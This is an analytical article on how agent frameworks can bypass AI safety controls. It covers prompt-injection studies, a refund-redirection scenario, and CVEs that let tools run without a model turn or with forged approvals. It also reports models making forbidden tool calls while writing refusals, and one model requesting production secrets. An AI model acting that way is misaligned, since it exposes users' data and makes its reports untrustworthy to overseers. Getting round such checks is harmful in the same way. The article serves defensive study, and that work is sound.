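# Agent orchestration frameworks as an attack surface for AI safety controls

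## What an agent framework does and where safety controls sit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model's output can trigger actions, such as reading a file, running code or sending an email. OpenAI, in *A practical guide to building AI agents*, divides an agent into a model, the tools it can use and the instructions that define its behaviour. Developers often connect these parts with a software library called an orchestration framework, which runs an agent by passing messages between a model, tools, memory and other agents. Common frameworks include LangChain and the related LangGraph, Microsoft's AutoGen, OpenAI's Agents SDK, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and the open-source OpenClaw. Cloud companies also host this kind of software as a service, as Amazon does with Bedrock AgentCore.

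Most safety controls depend on the same software. A safety control is any mechanism meant to stop or limit harmful actions, such as a refusal, a filter, an approval step, a permission, a sandbox or a log. A filter, for example, stops a harmful request only if some code passes it the request, waits for the result and acts on it. In an agent, that code belongs to the framework or to the developer who assembled the parts. A flaw in that code can disable a control that otherwise works.

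Researchers were slow to look at this layer. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to December 2025. About 66% covered attacks on the model's inputs, and only four papers (4.7%) covered the action layer, where tools run. Much of the evidence on frameworks dates from 2026, after the review's cutoff.

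### One request, step by step

In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a report-summarising agent in LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, then attacked it. A user asks the agent to summarise a project status report. The agent has a tool for summarising documents and another, not needed for the task, that can read a confidential file.

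The framework first assembles a prompt for the model from the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, whatever it has kept from earlier in the conversation, and the user's request. The system prompt is a safety control, but it works only as far as the model follows it. In the experiment, it prohibited needless use of sensitive tools and disclosure of confidential files. The framework can also run an input guardrail at this stage. Guardrails are checks outside the model that inspect its inputs, outputs or tool calls, and they run only if the framework calls them. According to OpenAI's documentation, an input guardrail in its Agents SDK starts alongside the model and tool calls by default, so a tool can start before the guardrail has finished its check. A developer who wants the agent to wait has to choose the blocking mode.

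The next step is a model turn, a single invocation of the model that may produce text or tool calls. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes what follows as a loop. If the model produces a final answer, the run ends. If it hands the task to another agent, that agent takes over. If it produces tool calls, the framework runs them, appends the results and invokes the model again, up to a limit on the number of turns. The pattern goes back to ReAct, an early agent design that alternated thought, action and observation. Refusal training takes effect inside the model turn. AI companies train their models to decline harmful requests, and that disposition lies in the model's weights, so framework code doesn't have to call it separately, but the model can refuse only if the framework invokes it.

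Suppose the model now produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Here the function is the summarising tool and the argument is the name of the report. The call does nothing until the dispatch layer, the framework code that handles tool calls, looks up the function and runs it. Most of the controls that can stop an action operate at this point. A tool permission determines which tools the dispatch layer will run for this agent. A tool guardrail checks the arguments or the result. An approval step pauses the run until a person confirms the call.

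LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for its approval step, shows how much of this depends on configuration. In the default mode, code runs after each model turn and before any tool, and compares the proposed calls with a list the developer wrote. If a call matches, the framework saves its state and waits for a person to approve, edit or reject the call. Calls to tools that are not on the list run without human approval.

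Then the function runs, and a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine the code an agent runs, can limit the damage. A well-built sandbox blocks attempts to read outside the permitted folder, regardless of what the model requested. It doesn't have to be called again for each action, but somebody has to start the tool inside it. Lazer and colleagues list no mandatory sandbox for LangChain or LangGraph, a choice of local or container execution for AutoGen, and a configurable sandbox for OpenClaw.

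The framework appends the result to the conversation and invokes the model again, so a stranger's words can enter the model's input through that result. Prompt injection is text from a user or document that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not authorise. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes direct injection, which an attacker puts in the request, from indirect injection, which an attacker plants in content that the agent retrieves. Lazer and colleagues tried both on the summarising agent, with four kinds of wording. Three failed in every framework. The fourth made the confidential file look necessary for a complete summary, and the agents in LangChain, LangGraph and OpenClaw called the tool that reads it, while the AutoGen agent did not. All of them ran gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the result gives little idea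 of how often these attacks would succeed against current models. It is better evidence about the software around the model, because three of the four set-ups had no separate check to stop the model's error from exposing the file.

During a run, the framework may save a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state from which it can resume. Approval steps depend on saved state because a reviewer may take hours to answer. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, the application stores the state, and the run later resumes with the person's decision. That decision can be lost when the run resumes, even without an attacker. LangChain lets developers add a rule that uses a call's arguments to determine whether it needs review, and the framework applies the rule again on resuming. LangChain warns that if the rule no longer requires review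 the second time, the tool runs and the reviewer's answer has no effect, even if it was a rejection.

An output guardrail can inspect the model's final answer before the user sees it. In the injection experiment, this would not have revealed a leak, because the three agents called the confidential-file tool but did not include the file's contents in their summaries. A log of tool calls would have shown the access afterwards, provided the dispatch layer recorded every call.

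| Step | Safety control | What has to happen for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt assembly | System prompt | The framework includes it, and the model follows it |
| Prompt assembly | Input guardrail | The framework calls it and waits for the verdict |
| Model turn | Refusal training | The framework invokes the model before any tool runs |
| Dispatch | Tool permission | The dispatch layer compares every call with the allowed tools |
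| Dispatch | Approval step | The framework pauses, keeps the exact call and obeys the answer on resuming |
| Dispatch and tool result | Tool guardrail | The dispatch layer calls it for each tool that has one |
| Execution | Sandbox | The developer or framework starts the tool inside it |
| Final answer | Output guardrail | The framework calls it before releasing the answer |
| All steps | Log | The framework writes an entry for every call and verdict |

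Each of these steps crosses at least one trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between components with different privileges. Lazer and colleagues count seven such boundaries in an agent, including those between outside content and the model, between the model and its tools, and between one agent and another. They also caution that a framework may support a control without enforcing it. Enforcement gaps are wider in systems with several agents. In OpenAI's SDK, for example, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer, so OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

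### The reference monitor, complete mediation and the confused deputy

That advice goes back at least to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for a US Air Force panel on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Its central idea is the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of authorised uses. Anderson required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

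Anderson then checked a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, against that standard. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check turned off, even when acting on a user's behalf. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, someone had to verify 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

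An orchestration framework similarly acts for the user with privileges that the user's text does not have. By Anderson's reasoning, any part of the framework that can run a tool without going through the check belongs to the security mechanism and must be as tamper-proof and testable as the check.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) made constant checking one of its eight design principles, under the name complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, still used the list in a computer security course. Complete mediation applies during start-up, recovery and shutdown as well as normal running, so for an agent it also applies when resuming from a checkpoint. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Any design that saves time by remembering an earlier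 check is suspect, because the authority may have changed since.

Two other principles on the list apply to the summarising agent. Least privilege gives a program only the access its job needs. It would have removed the confidential-file tool, so the injection could not have made the agent call it. Fail-safe defaults deny access unless it has been granted, so anything the designers overlook stays forbidden. LangChain's approval list does the opposite, because a tool that a developer gives the agent but forgets to list runs without review. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that a mistake in a scheme that grants permission tends to show up quickly as a refusal, while a mistake in a scheme that lists exclusions allows access and may go unnoticed in normal use.

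The hard part is identifying the source of a request. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of what goes wrong. It describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and that also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. When a user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, the compiler overwrote it and the billing information was lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler had two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which to use for a given write. Checking for forbidden file names was not a solution, because users had good reasons to write in other directories and the set of sensitive files kept growing. Hardy instead proposed the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and carries permission to use it.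 The compiler would then write the user's output with the user's token.

The summarising agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the operator's permission to read files, but it acts on words that may come from whoever wrote the report. The dispatch layer receives the same tool call whether the instruction came from the user or the report. The agent's position is arguably worse, because the compiler received the file name as a separate argument, whereas the model reads the request and the report in one stream of text. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of authorisation in agents, includes an audit of OpenClaw and three related runtimes. Three of the four checked the sender in some way, for example by reserving certain tools for the owner. The audit found no check in any of the four that related a tool call to the requesting user's permissions or to the source of the content that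 caused it.

### Packages and vulnerability records

Developers download most of these frameworks as packages (named, versioned bundles of code) from public package registries such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The installer usually also fetches the other packages a framework needs, so a developer who installs one framework may end up running code from dozens of unfamiliar authors.

A disclosed flaw normally receives a CVE, a public identifier made up of a year and a serial number, so that vendors, registries and users know they are referring to the same flaw. Many CVE records also include a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions about whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, whether the attack requires an account or some action by the victim, and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability.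 A formula then calculates the score from the answers.

CVSS severity scores need careful reading. *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), a record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists a score of 9.3 for a flaw in Google's ADK. That score came from Google, and NVD had made no assessment of its own when it published the record in July 2026. *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026), an entry in OSV, an open database of package vulnerabilities, gives 9.6 to a malicious release of a guardrail library. The higher score does not mean the release is worse than the ADK flaw, because the two scores come from different versions of CVSS with different formulas. A score also does not show how exposed a particular agent is. *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), AWS's disclosure of a flaw that let users run an agent's tools directly, notes that an agent with no configured tools could not run any.

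### Four ways a control fails

The four groups below sort failures by which link between control and action broke. They are a working arrangement, not an established taxonomy, and some cases fit more than one.

Sometimes the framework never calls the control because a route to the dispatch layer bypasses it. In the AWS flaw, for example, a tool could run without a model turn. Skipping a step also skips every safeguard attached to it, so the model had no chance to refuse. More testing of the control will not expose the problem, because the control works when it is called. Someone has to trace every route by which a tool can start.

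A control can also check something different from what later runs. In one of Lazer and colleagues' experiments, agents in all four frameworks validated a file path, but the path led somewhere else by the time they read it. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted relying on the remembered result of an earlier check in this way. The fix is to check at the moment of use.

In other cases the control works, but an attacker forges its decision or the framework loses it. The ADK flaw let an attacker forge the confirmation of a tool call, while LangChain ignored a rejection without any attacker involved. The ADK case also fits the group in which the control is never called, because the framework failed to check whether the agent was entitled to use the tool.

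Finally, someone can replace the control's own code. In May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a Python library for building guardrails, on PyPI, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*. Anderson warned in 1972 that when a manufacturer maintains the software, the buyer cannot guarantee that nobody has inserted a "trap door". Even perfect mediation gives no protection here, because the framework calls code that the attacker wrote.

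All four failures occur in the path between a control and the action it governs. A control can also produce the wrong result even when it receives the right input at the right time, as when a filter misses a harmful request or a model complies with one it should have refused.

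## How refusals and content filters behave inside an agent

AI companies train and test refusals mostly on written replies, in which the model either helps with a harmful request or declines. An orchestration framework keeps the model's weights but changes nearly everything else about that setup. It may split the request into subtasks, so that a second agent sees only a fragment that looks harmless on its own. It also adds instructions, tool descriptions and tool results, so by the tenth model turn the request may be a small part of what the model reads.

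Declining in words is enough to prevent harm in chat, but it may not be in an agent, because the model can produce a refusal and a tool call in the same run, and the dispatch layer acts only on the call.

Researchers began to measure the problem in 2024. AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents malicious tasks and the tools to carry them out, found leading models surprisingly compliant. BrowserART tested models that operate a web browser. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that BrowserART's GPT-4o agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours after people reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat. The rewording may explain some of that difference, and GPT-4o is a 2024 model. Studies from 2026 use newer models and separate the causes better.

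### Giving a model tools

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave harmful tasks from AgentHarm to eight open-weight models, moving in steps from plain chat to tool use. In plain chat, the models refused 73% to nearly 100% of the tasks. Adding a system prompt that encouraged tool use, with no tools available, had little effect, with changes ranging from a 2-point fall to an 8-point rise. Showing the models the tools but telling them to answer in conversation cut refusal rates by 6 to 39 points. When the researchers told the models to carry out the task with a tool, the total fall was 15.5 to 84.4 points. Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing 94% of the tasks to refusing 10%, while Gemma 4 12B still refused 78%.

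Rodríguez and colleagues could tell harmful requests from harmless ones from the models' internal activations, with or without tools. With tools, however, that signal had to be much stronger before a model refused. Some of the gap may come from scoring, because a second model judged the chat replies, while in the tool conditions the researchers checked whether the model had called the target function.

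*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) looked only at requests that a model had already refused in chat, because a model that rarely refuses in chat can't show much of a drop in refusals when it is given tools. The researchers wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law and tested five open-weight models, most of them from 2024 or early 2025. Once the models had tools, they made an unsafe call for 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. The researchers only added tool descriptions to the model's context, which is the least that any agent framework does, and used no memory, planning or orchestration. The tool prompts named specific tools and the chat prompts did not, so wording may explain part of the difference.

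Gupta and colleagues also identified a pattern of activation associated with refusing and restored it to its level in chat. This prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling tools at all. A safety reminder in the system prompt was easier to add, though its effect also varied by model. It cut the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B.

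Cartagena and Teixeira tested stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in February 2026. They compared what each of six models wrote with what it did in the same run. The models worked in six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and finance, with mock tools that gave access to sensitive data. Under a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of the runs with harmful requests, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Most of Claude's lead came from using tools less often. Among runs with at least one tool call, no model avoided forbidden calls in more than 24%.

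The models' written replies did not reliably reflect their actions. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal, but it had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude's share was 7%. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message, after the tool calls had finished, so a filter that read only that message would have found a proper refusal.

The wording of the system prompt had a large effect. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs when instructed to verify that each action was authorised, and in 16% when encouraged to call tools proactively. Across the six models, the gap between the best and worst wording ranged from 21 to 57 percentage points. Prompt wording is therefore a confound in any comparison between chat and agents. A framework can also weaken refusals through this wording, because frameworks and the developers who use them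 write much of the system prompt.

### Putting a whole framework around the model

Most real agents surround the model with more than a list of tools. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) ran five published science agents with each of four GPT models. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to each model alone and to the same model inside each agent's harness, their term for the prompts and software around the model. They also ran an adaptive attack, in which a program keeps rewording a request in response to the model's answers.

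| Model | Direct requests: change in harmful answers with a harness | Adaptive attack: success on the model alone | Adaptive attack: success with a harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to +70 points | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 to +46 points | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −2 to +18 points | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | −2 to 0 points | 2% | 8–30% |

On direct requests, a harness called DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 72%, but no harness raised the rate for GPT-6-Luna, the newest model in the test. Another harness, STELLA, left all four models at or slightly below their usual rates. But under the adaptive attack, every harness made GPT-6-Luna easier to break. Lee and colleagues ran that attack only once per combination, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

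It is also unclear which part of a harness is responsible for the increase in harmful answers. A judge counts an answer as harmful only if it meaningfully advances the request, and a harness built for chemistry can supply knowledge that the model lacks for difficult tasks. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a more capable agent rather than a model more willing to help.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the largest controlled study, found much smaller effects. Gringras scored 60,112 answers from six models, each used directly and through three common agent designs. The first was the ReAct loop. The second added a critic, in which the same model was called again to review the draft answer for safety and accuracy. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts, gave each part to a separate worker and combined the results. ReAct and the critic each lowered the average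 safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as practically equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

Much of the map-reduce loss arose because most of the questions were multiple-choice and the step that split them usually dropped the answer options before the workers saw them. Putting the options back recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the five models that Gringras retested, and none of it for Llama 4. The loss is partly an artefact of the test, but it also shows that splitting a task can leave the agent doing the work without the information it needs to answer safely.

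Gringras's results fit those of Rodríguez and colleagues better than they first appear to. His agents had only a calculator, a text search and a notepad, and his benchmarks covered bias, flattery, truthfulness and excessive refusal, so the agents had no harmful action to take. Both studies suggest that an agent-style prompt or loop has little effect by itself. The large drops in refusal appeared when the model could see a tool that would carry out the harmful request.

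A framework can also add protection. In Gringras's study, the critic raised the average score on a truthfulness benchmark from 83.5% to 87.6%. However, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions about social bias where the passage stated the answer.

### Comparing one framework with another

There is little evidence for a general ranking of agent frameworks by safety. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security benchmark, ran eight models on the same tasks in OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw. The average security scores were close, at 51.8, 50.4 and 52.3 respectively. Individual models' scores shifted by up to 15 points between frameworks, but no framework was best for every model.

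*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three agent frameworks. The attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot, though with 120 test cases, some of that difference could be chance. NemoClaw is Nvidia's sandboxed version of OpenClaw, with limits on network and file access. Those limits did not lower the overall success rate. An attack could succeed by getting a false value into a draft email, which a restriction on network traffic does not prevent.

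Penetration tests, in which researchers attack a working system, have found wider gaps. In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) built the same university assistant in AutoGen and in CrewAI, another framework for teams of agents. They ran 13 attacks on each version with each of five models. The AutoGen version rejected 34 of 65 attacks (52.3%), and the CrewAI version rejected 20 of 65 (30.8%).

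Nguyen and Husain attribute the gap partly to how the frameworks pass on context. In AutoGen, the agent that takes over a task receives the whole conversation. In CrewAI, a central agent often rewrites the request as a subtask, which can remove signs that something is wrong. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing only how context is passed on. Two of the five models, Grok 2 and Nova Pro, account for 10 of the 14 additional successes on CrewAI. Seven of the 13 attacks only sought information about the system, such as the names of its agents and tools. An attempt counted as a success even if an outside safeguard then blocked it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had earlier tested the same two frameworks and concluded that most of the risks did not depend on the choice between them.

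The way a framework connects to its tools could also affect how often attacks succeed. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods across 3,250 attack scenarios and seven models. In function calling, the application gives the model its tool definitions directly and runs the calls itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that puts tools on separate servers. Attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time with function calling and 62.6% with MCP. The difference came from attacks on the surrounding software, which succeeded 88% of the time with function calling and 57% with MCP. MCP did worse against attacks on the model, such as prompt injection, which succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 59% for function calling. Gasmi and colleagues suggest that separate servers limit the spread of software attacks, while the richer context that MCP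 passes to the model gives an attacker more places to hide instructions.

The idea that each method trades one weakness for another is reasonable, but these percentages are a weak basis for choosing between them. Some scenarios assume that the attacker can already intercept traffic or add a tool, so they measure much more than refusals. The paper also gives two sets of success rates for simple attacks, and MCP is more vulnerable in one (60% against 56%) but less vulnerable in the other (38.7% against 45.3%). Five-step attacks succeeded far more often than one-step attacks (95% against 35% in one configuration), even though the paper counts a chain as successful only if every step succeeds.

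### What guardrails inspect when one agent hands over to another

Because refusals vary so much with context, developers also rely on guardrails and approval steps. According to their documentation, LangChain's approval step and the guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK cover quite different parts of a run.

| Part of the run | OpenAI's Agents SDK | LangChain's approval step |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Input guardrail, for the first agent only | No check |
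| Proposed tool call | Tool guardrail, if the tool has one | Review by a person, if the tool is on the developer's list |
| Tool result | Tool guardrail, if the tool has one | No check |
| Final answer | Output guardrail, for the agent that gives the answer | No check |

For example, a shop might build its support system with OpenAI's SDK. One agent receives customers and hands billing questions to a second, which can open invoices and issue refunds. The developer has put an input guardrail on the first agent and an output guardrail on the second, but none on the tools.

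A customer asks why a seller has charged her twice. The input guardrail checks her question and lets it through. The first agent then hands the conversation to the billing agent, and no input guardrail runs during the handoff.

The billing agent then opens the seller's invoice, which contains an indirect prompt injection directing refunds to a different account. The input filter doesn't check the invoice because it ran only once, on an earlier message. If the model follows the planted text, it calls the refund tool, and the dispatch layer runs the call, sending the money to the wrong account. The output guardrail then checks only the model's reply, which says that the refund is on its way, so the transfer goes through even though both filters work as documented.

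A stricter input filter would not have helped, because the customer's question was harmless. Dehghantanha and Homayoun class tool outputs as untrusted, along with user input and outside content, which implies that the invoice needs its own check. A tool guardrail could scan the invoice for instructions, but it would have to recognise every way of phrasing them. A guardrail on the refund tool is simpler, because it can compare the destination account with the customer's record regardless of how the instruction reached the model.

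In some of their runs, Cartagena and Teixeira used a set of fixed rules to inspect each tool call, block forbidden ones and remove personal data from the results. Under the neutral system prompt, the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and then revealed personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the rules, so the drop came from the rules rather than from a change in the models' behaviour.

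One of those runs shows why a model's judgement is a poor substitute for such rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that a prompt was trying to manipulate it and decided not to help bypass security. It then requested four production secrets, including a database password, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. The rules blocked the requests in that run, but the same calls would have gone through in the runs without rules.

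## Tools that run without a decision by the model or a person

The rules in that experiment checked every tool call, wherever it came from. Many other safeguards work only if the call came from the model. But a tool call is structured data, and if a user, a saved conversation or another program can supply data in the same format, the dispatch layer may run a tool that the model never called.

Security researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented a group of such flaws, under the name CoreBreak, at the Black Hat USA conference on 5 August 2026. The flaws were in products from AWS, Google and Vercel, a company that makes software for building web and AI applications. Straiker, an AI security company that previewed the talk, described CoreBreak as a way to use agents to steal credentials.

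In its bulletin, AWS describes a tool running "without model mediation". Model mediation means that every tool call comes from a model turn. Refusals, the system prompt and filters around the model all depend on this, so an agent with no other safeguards cannot stop a call made without a model turn.

Wysopal writes in *Who Authorized That Tool Call?* that each product accepted a substitute for the model's authorisation without proof that the model had given it. Wysopal, who co-founded the security company Veracode and has spent years on Black Hat's review board, also stresses that the attacks had very different starting conditions. The fix dates below come from *CoreBreak*, a technical comparison that trackr.live drafted with AI models and had a person review.

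| Product | What an attacker needed | What the software wrongly accepted | CVSS score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness (CVE-2026-18830) | Authenticated access to the agent | A tool call written by the caller | 8.6 | On AWS's servers, by 31 July 2026 |
| Google ADK for Python (CVE-2026-18236) | A way to add or change events in the session history | A forged confirmation | 9.3 | Version 2.5.0, 16 July |
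| Vercel's Codex harness (CVE-2026-64650) | Linux, an active session with tools on the host, and untrusted code in the sandbox | A process that resembled an approved helper | 6.3 | Version 1.0.29, 10 July |
| Vercel's OpenCode harness (CVE-2026-64651) | The same | The same | 6.3 | Version 1.0.28, 10 July |

### A tool call written by the caller

The AgentCore harness is a managed service, so AWS runs the agent's loop and the customer configures its tools. An application sends the harness messages and receives the agent's answer. If the last message in a request contained a tool call, the harness could run the named tool immediately. It did not check whether the call came from the model or from whoever sent the request.

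A framework can have a legitimate reason to run a tool without consulting the model first. When a run pauses after the model has made a tool call, the saved conversation ends with that call. On resuming, the framework can run that call directly, whereas a new model turn would take time and might produce a different call. Strands, Amazon's open-source agent SDK, works this way, and its release notes list the skipped model turn as a new feature. According to trackr.live, which describes Strands as the SDK underneath the AgentCore harness, the shortcut is sound as long as the framework itself produced every message in the history.

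To exploit the AWS flaw, an attacker had to be an authenticated caller, and could run only the tools configured for that harness. The restriction on tools held because the list of available tools did not depend on the model. A developer who had given the agent few tools therefore had some protection, even though none of the safeguards around the model applied.

How much the first limit helps depends on who the callers are. AWS's documentation, as quoted by trackr.live, warns that anyone who passes authentication can reach the harness's tools. It leaves AWS customers to decide who may call the harness and to validate what callers send. If all the callers are administrators who could use the same tools anyway, the flaw gives them little extra access. The flaw is worse for the shop's support agent, because the shop's customers may ask for a refund but have no authority to call the refund tool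 with an amount and account of their choice.

Before a request reaches the agent's loop, AWS now rejects any tool calls that the caller placed in the final message. Customers of the managed harness did not have to do anything.

### Whether Strands has been fixed

That repair does not extend to Strands itself. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* documents the behaviour as part of how the Python SDK works. An agent treats its message history as trusted, and if the latest message contains a tool call, the agent runs it without calling the model first. The application has to keep untrusted data out of the history.

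Strands Agents advises developers to build the history only from their own application's records. If an application must accept messages from callers, it should remove tool calls from the end of the history until the last message contains none. This prevents callers from triggering the tool directly, but a forged tool result elsewhere in the history can still mislead the model. AgentCore Runtime, which hosts developers' own agents, does not filter such content on the server either, according to AWS documentation quoted by trackr.live.

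It is debatable whether this is a vulnerability in Strands. According to trackr.live, the fault lies with any application that passes a caller's structured input straight to the agent, because the SDK behaves safely when the history is trusted. That describes the code fairly, but the default is the opposite of fail-safe. A developer who has not read the warning gets no error or refusal when untrusted input contains a tool call.

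There is no clear evidence that Strands has since changed. In early August 2026, trackr.live found the shortcut still in the code, and Wysopal, writing after the conference, also described it as present. In November, Fiddler (2026), which sells AI monitoring software, raised the minimum Strands version its package accepts to 1.62.0. Fiddler's release notes mention three security advisories affecting versions before 1.48.0, but identify them only by number, so it is unclear whether any concerns skipped model turns. Developers should assume the behaviour remains unless Strands Agents announces otherwise.

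An ordinary dependency scan will not show whether a particular application is exposed, because scanners look for advisories attached to version numbers, and Wysopal notes that this behaviour has no conventional patched version. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components, can show that an application contains Strands, but someone still has to trace whether a caller's data can reach the message history.

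### What an approval must be tied to

The ADK flaw concerned an approval step. According to ADK's documentation, which labels the feature experimental, a developer can require confirmation for every use of a tool or only for certain arguments, such as reimbursements above $1,000. When the agent calls such a tool, ADK pauses it and sends a confirmation request with an identifier. The answer should carry the same identifier and can come from a dialog box or another program, such as one that collects approvals by email. ADK then resumes the tool.

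An attacker who could add or alter events in the session history could forge that answer. According to NVD, ADK did not verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the arguments in the confirmation matched the original call. trackr.live adds that ADK did not match the tool's name either. An identifier cannot replace these checks, because it links an answer to a request without showing that their contents match.

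Suppose the developer of the summarising agent requires a manager's approval before the agent can read a confidential file. The model asks to read a project's budget, and the manager agrees. If the framework does not check that the arguments match those in the original call, the manager's approval can be used to read the payroll file instead. If it does not check that the tool matches, the approval can be used to delete the budget, provided the agent has a tool for deleting files.

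The approval must also belong to the right agent. The developer may have given one agent in an application a tool for sending email but withheld it from the summarising agent. If the framework runs any tool named in a confirmation, a forged confirmation can make the summarising agent send an email anyway. This is worse than the AWS flaw, where the limit on which tools an agent could use still applied.

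The framework should also check that the tool named in a confirmation actually requires one. The summarising tool is harmless enough to run without the manager's approval, so the framework never requests confirmation for it, and it should start only when the model calls it. If the framework accepts a confirmation for it anyway, the approval step can start a tool that neither the model nor a person decided to run.

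When a rule depends on a call's arguments, it is even more important that the call a framework checks exactly matches the call it runs. The $1,000 threshold is ineffective if the framework checks one amount against it and then pays another.

OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) lists all versions before 2.5.0 as affected, but the true range is probably narrower because ADK for Python only gained tool confirmation in version 1.14.0. According to trackr.live, version 2.5.0 also fixed a second flaw, in which ADK's mode for resuming stopped runs accepted tool calls inside events written by the user. This flaw is more like the AWS one than a forged approval, and the CVE record does not mention it.

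Google's score of 9.3 is based on the assumption that an attacker needs no privileges and no special conditions in the deployment. In practice, an attacker needs access to the session history, which may require an account, depending on how the developer built the application. trackr.live defends the score, partly because many organisations rely on this feature to ensure that a person approves high-impact actions. Both points are reasonable if the score describes a badly exposed agent rather than a typical one.

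The flaw also makes older audit records less reliable. A saved approval from before version 2.5.0 does not by itself prove that the action the person saw was the one that ran. Most of these approvals may well be genuine, but an auditor would need separate evidence of which tool ADK ran and with what arguments. That evidence needs its own protection, because an attacker who can rewrite the saved history may also be able to alter it.

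### A process that resembled an approved helper

Two Vercel packages connect the company's agent software to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. The coding agent works in a sandbox, but some tools run outside it on the host, including tools that look up secrets, deploy software or call cloud services. A relay passes requests from the sandbox to those tools.

The relay had to distinguish an approved helper program from everything else in the sandbox. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* describes the relay's fallback method, which accepted any process whose command line contained the path of the helper's script. A command line shows how someone started a program, but it does not prove which program is making the request, let alone that a model asked for the tool. Untrusted code in the sandbox could therefore use any tool the host made available.

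The score is lower partly because the attack requires untrusted code to be running in the sandbox already. A coding agent can meet this condition in its ordinary work, because it may install and build other people's software. NVD gives a malicious dependency and a build script as examples. The score's components also rate the effect on other systems as high and the effect on the package itself as low or absent. Even if the sandbox perfectly confined the code's own actions, the relay would still carry the code's requests to the host.

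Both fixes removed the fallback. The relay now requires a short-lived, single-use authorisation that matches the tool name and input of a call Vercel's software observed the model make. This gives the dispatch layer evidence of where the call came from, and the single-use limit prevents a program from repeating a call the model made earlier. A person's approval needs the same properties. For anyone who could not update, NVD recommended keeping untrusted repositories and dependencies away from the harness, or restricting the host's tools to non-sensitive operations.

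AWS chose a narrower fix that blocks one kind of message on one route. This fixes the reported flaw, but it doesn't give the dispatch layer a general way to tell whether a tool call is genuine, so any other route through which callers could supply a tool call would need its own check.

The public records for the Vercel flaws contain errors that could mislead a team checking for affected software. NVD's description of the Codex flaw names the OpenCode package. Lutra Security's *AI SDK OpenCode Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026) reproduces a record that lists version 1.0.28 as containing the OpenCode fix but also lists every version below 1.0.29 as affected. Versions 1.0.29 and later are unaffected under either reading.

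### Why this is different from prompt injection

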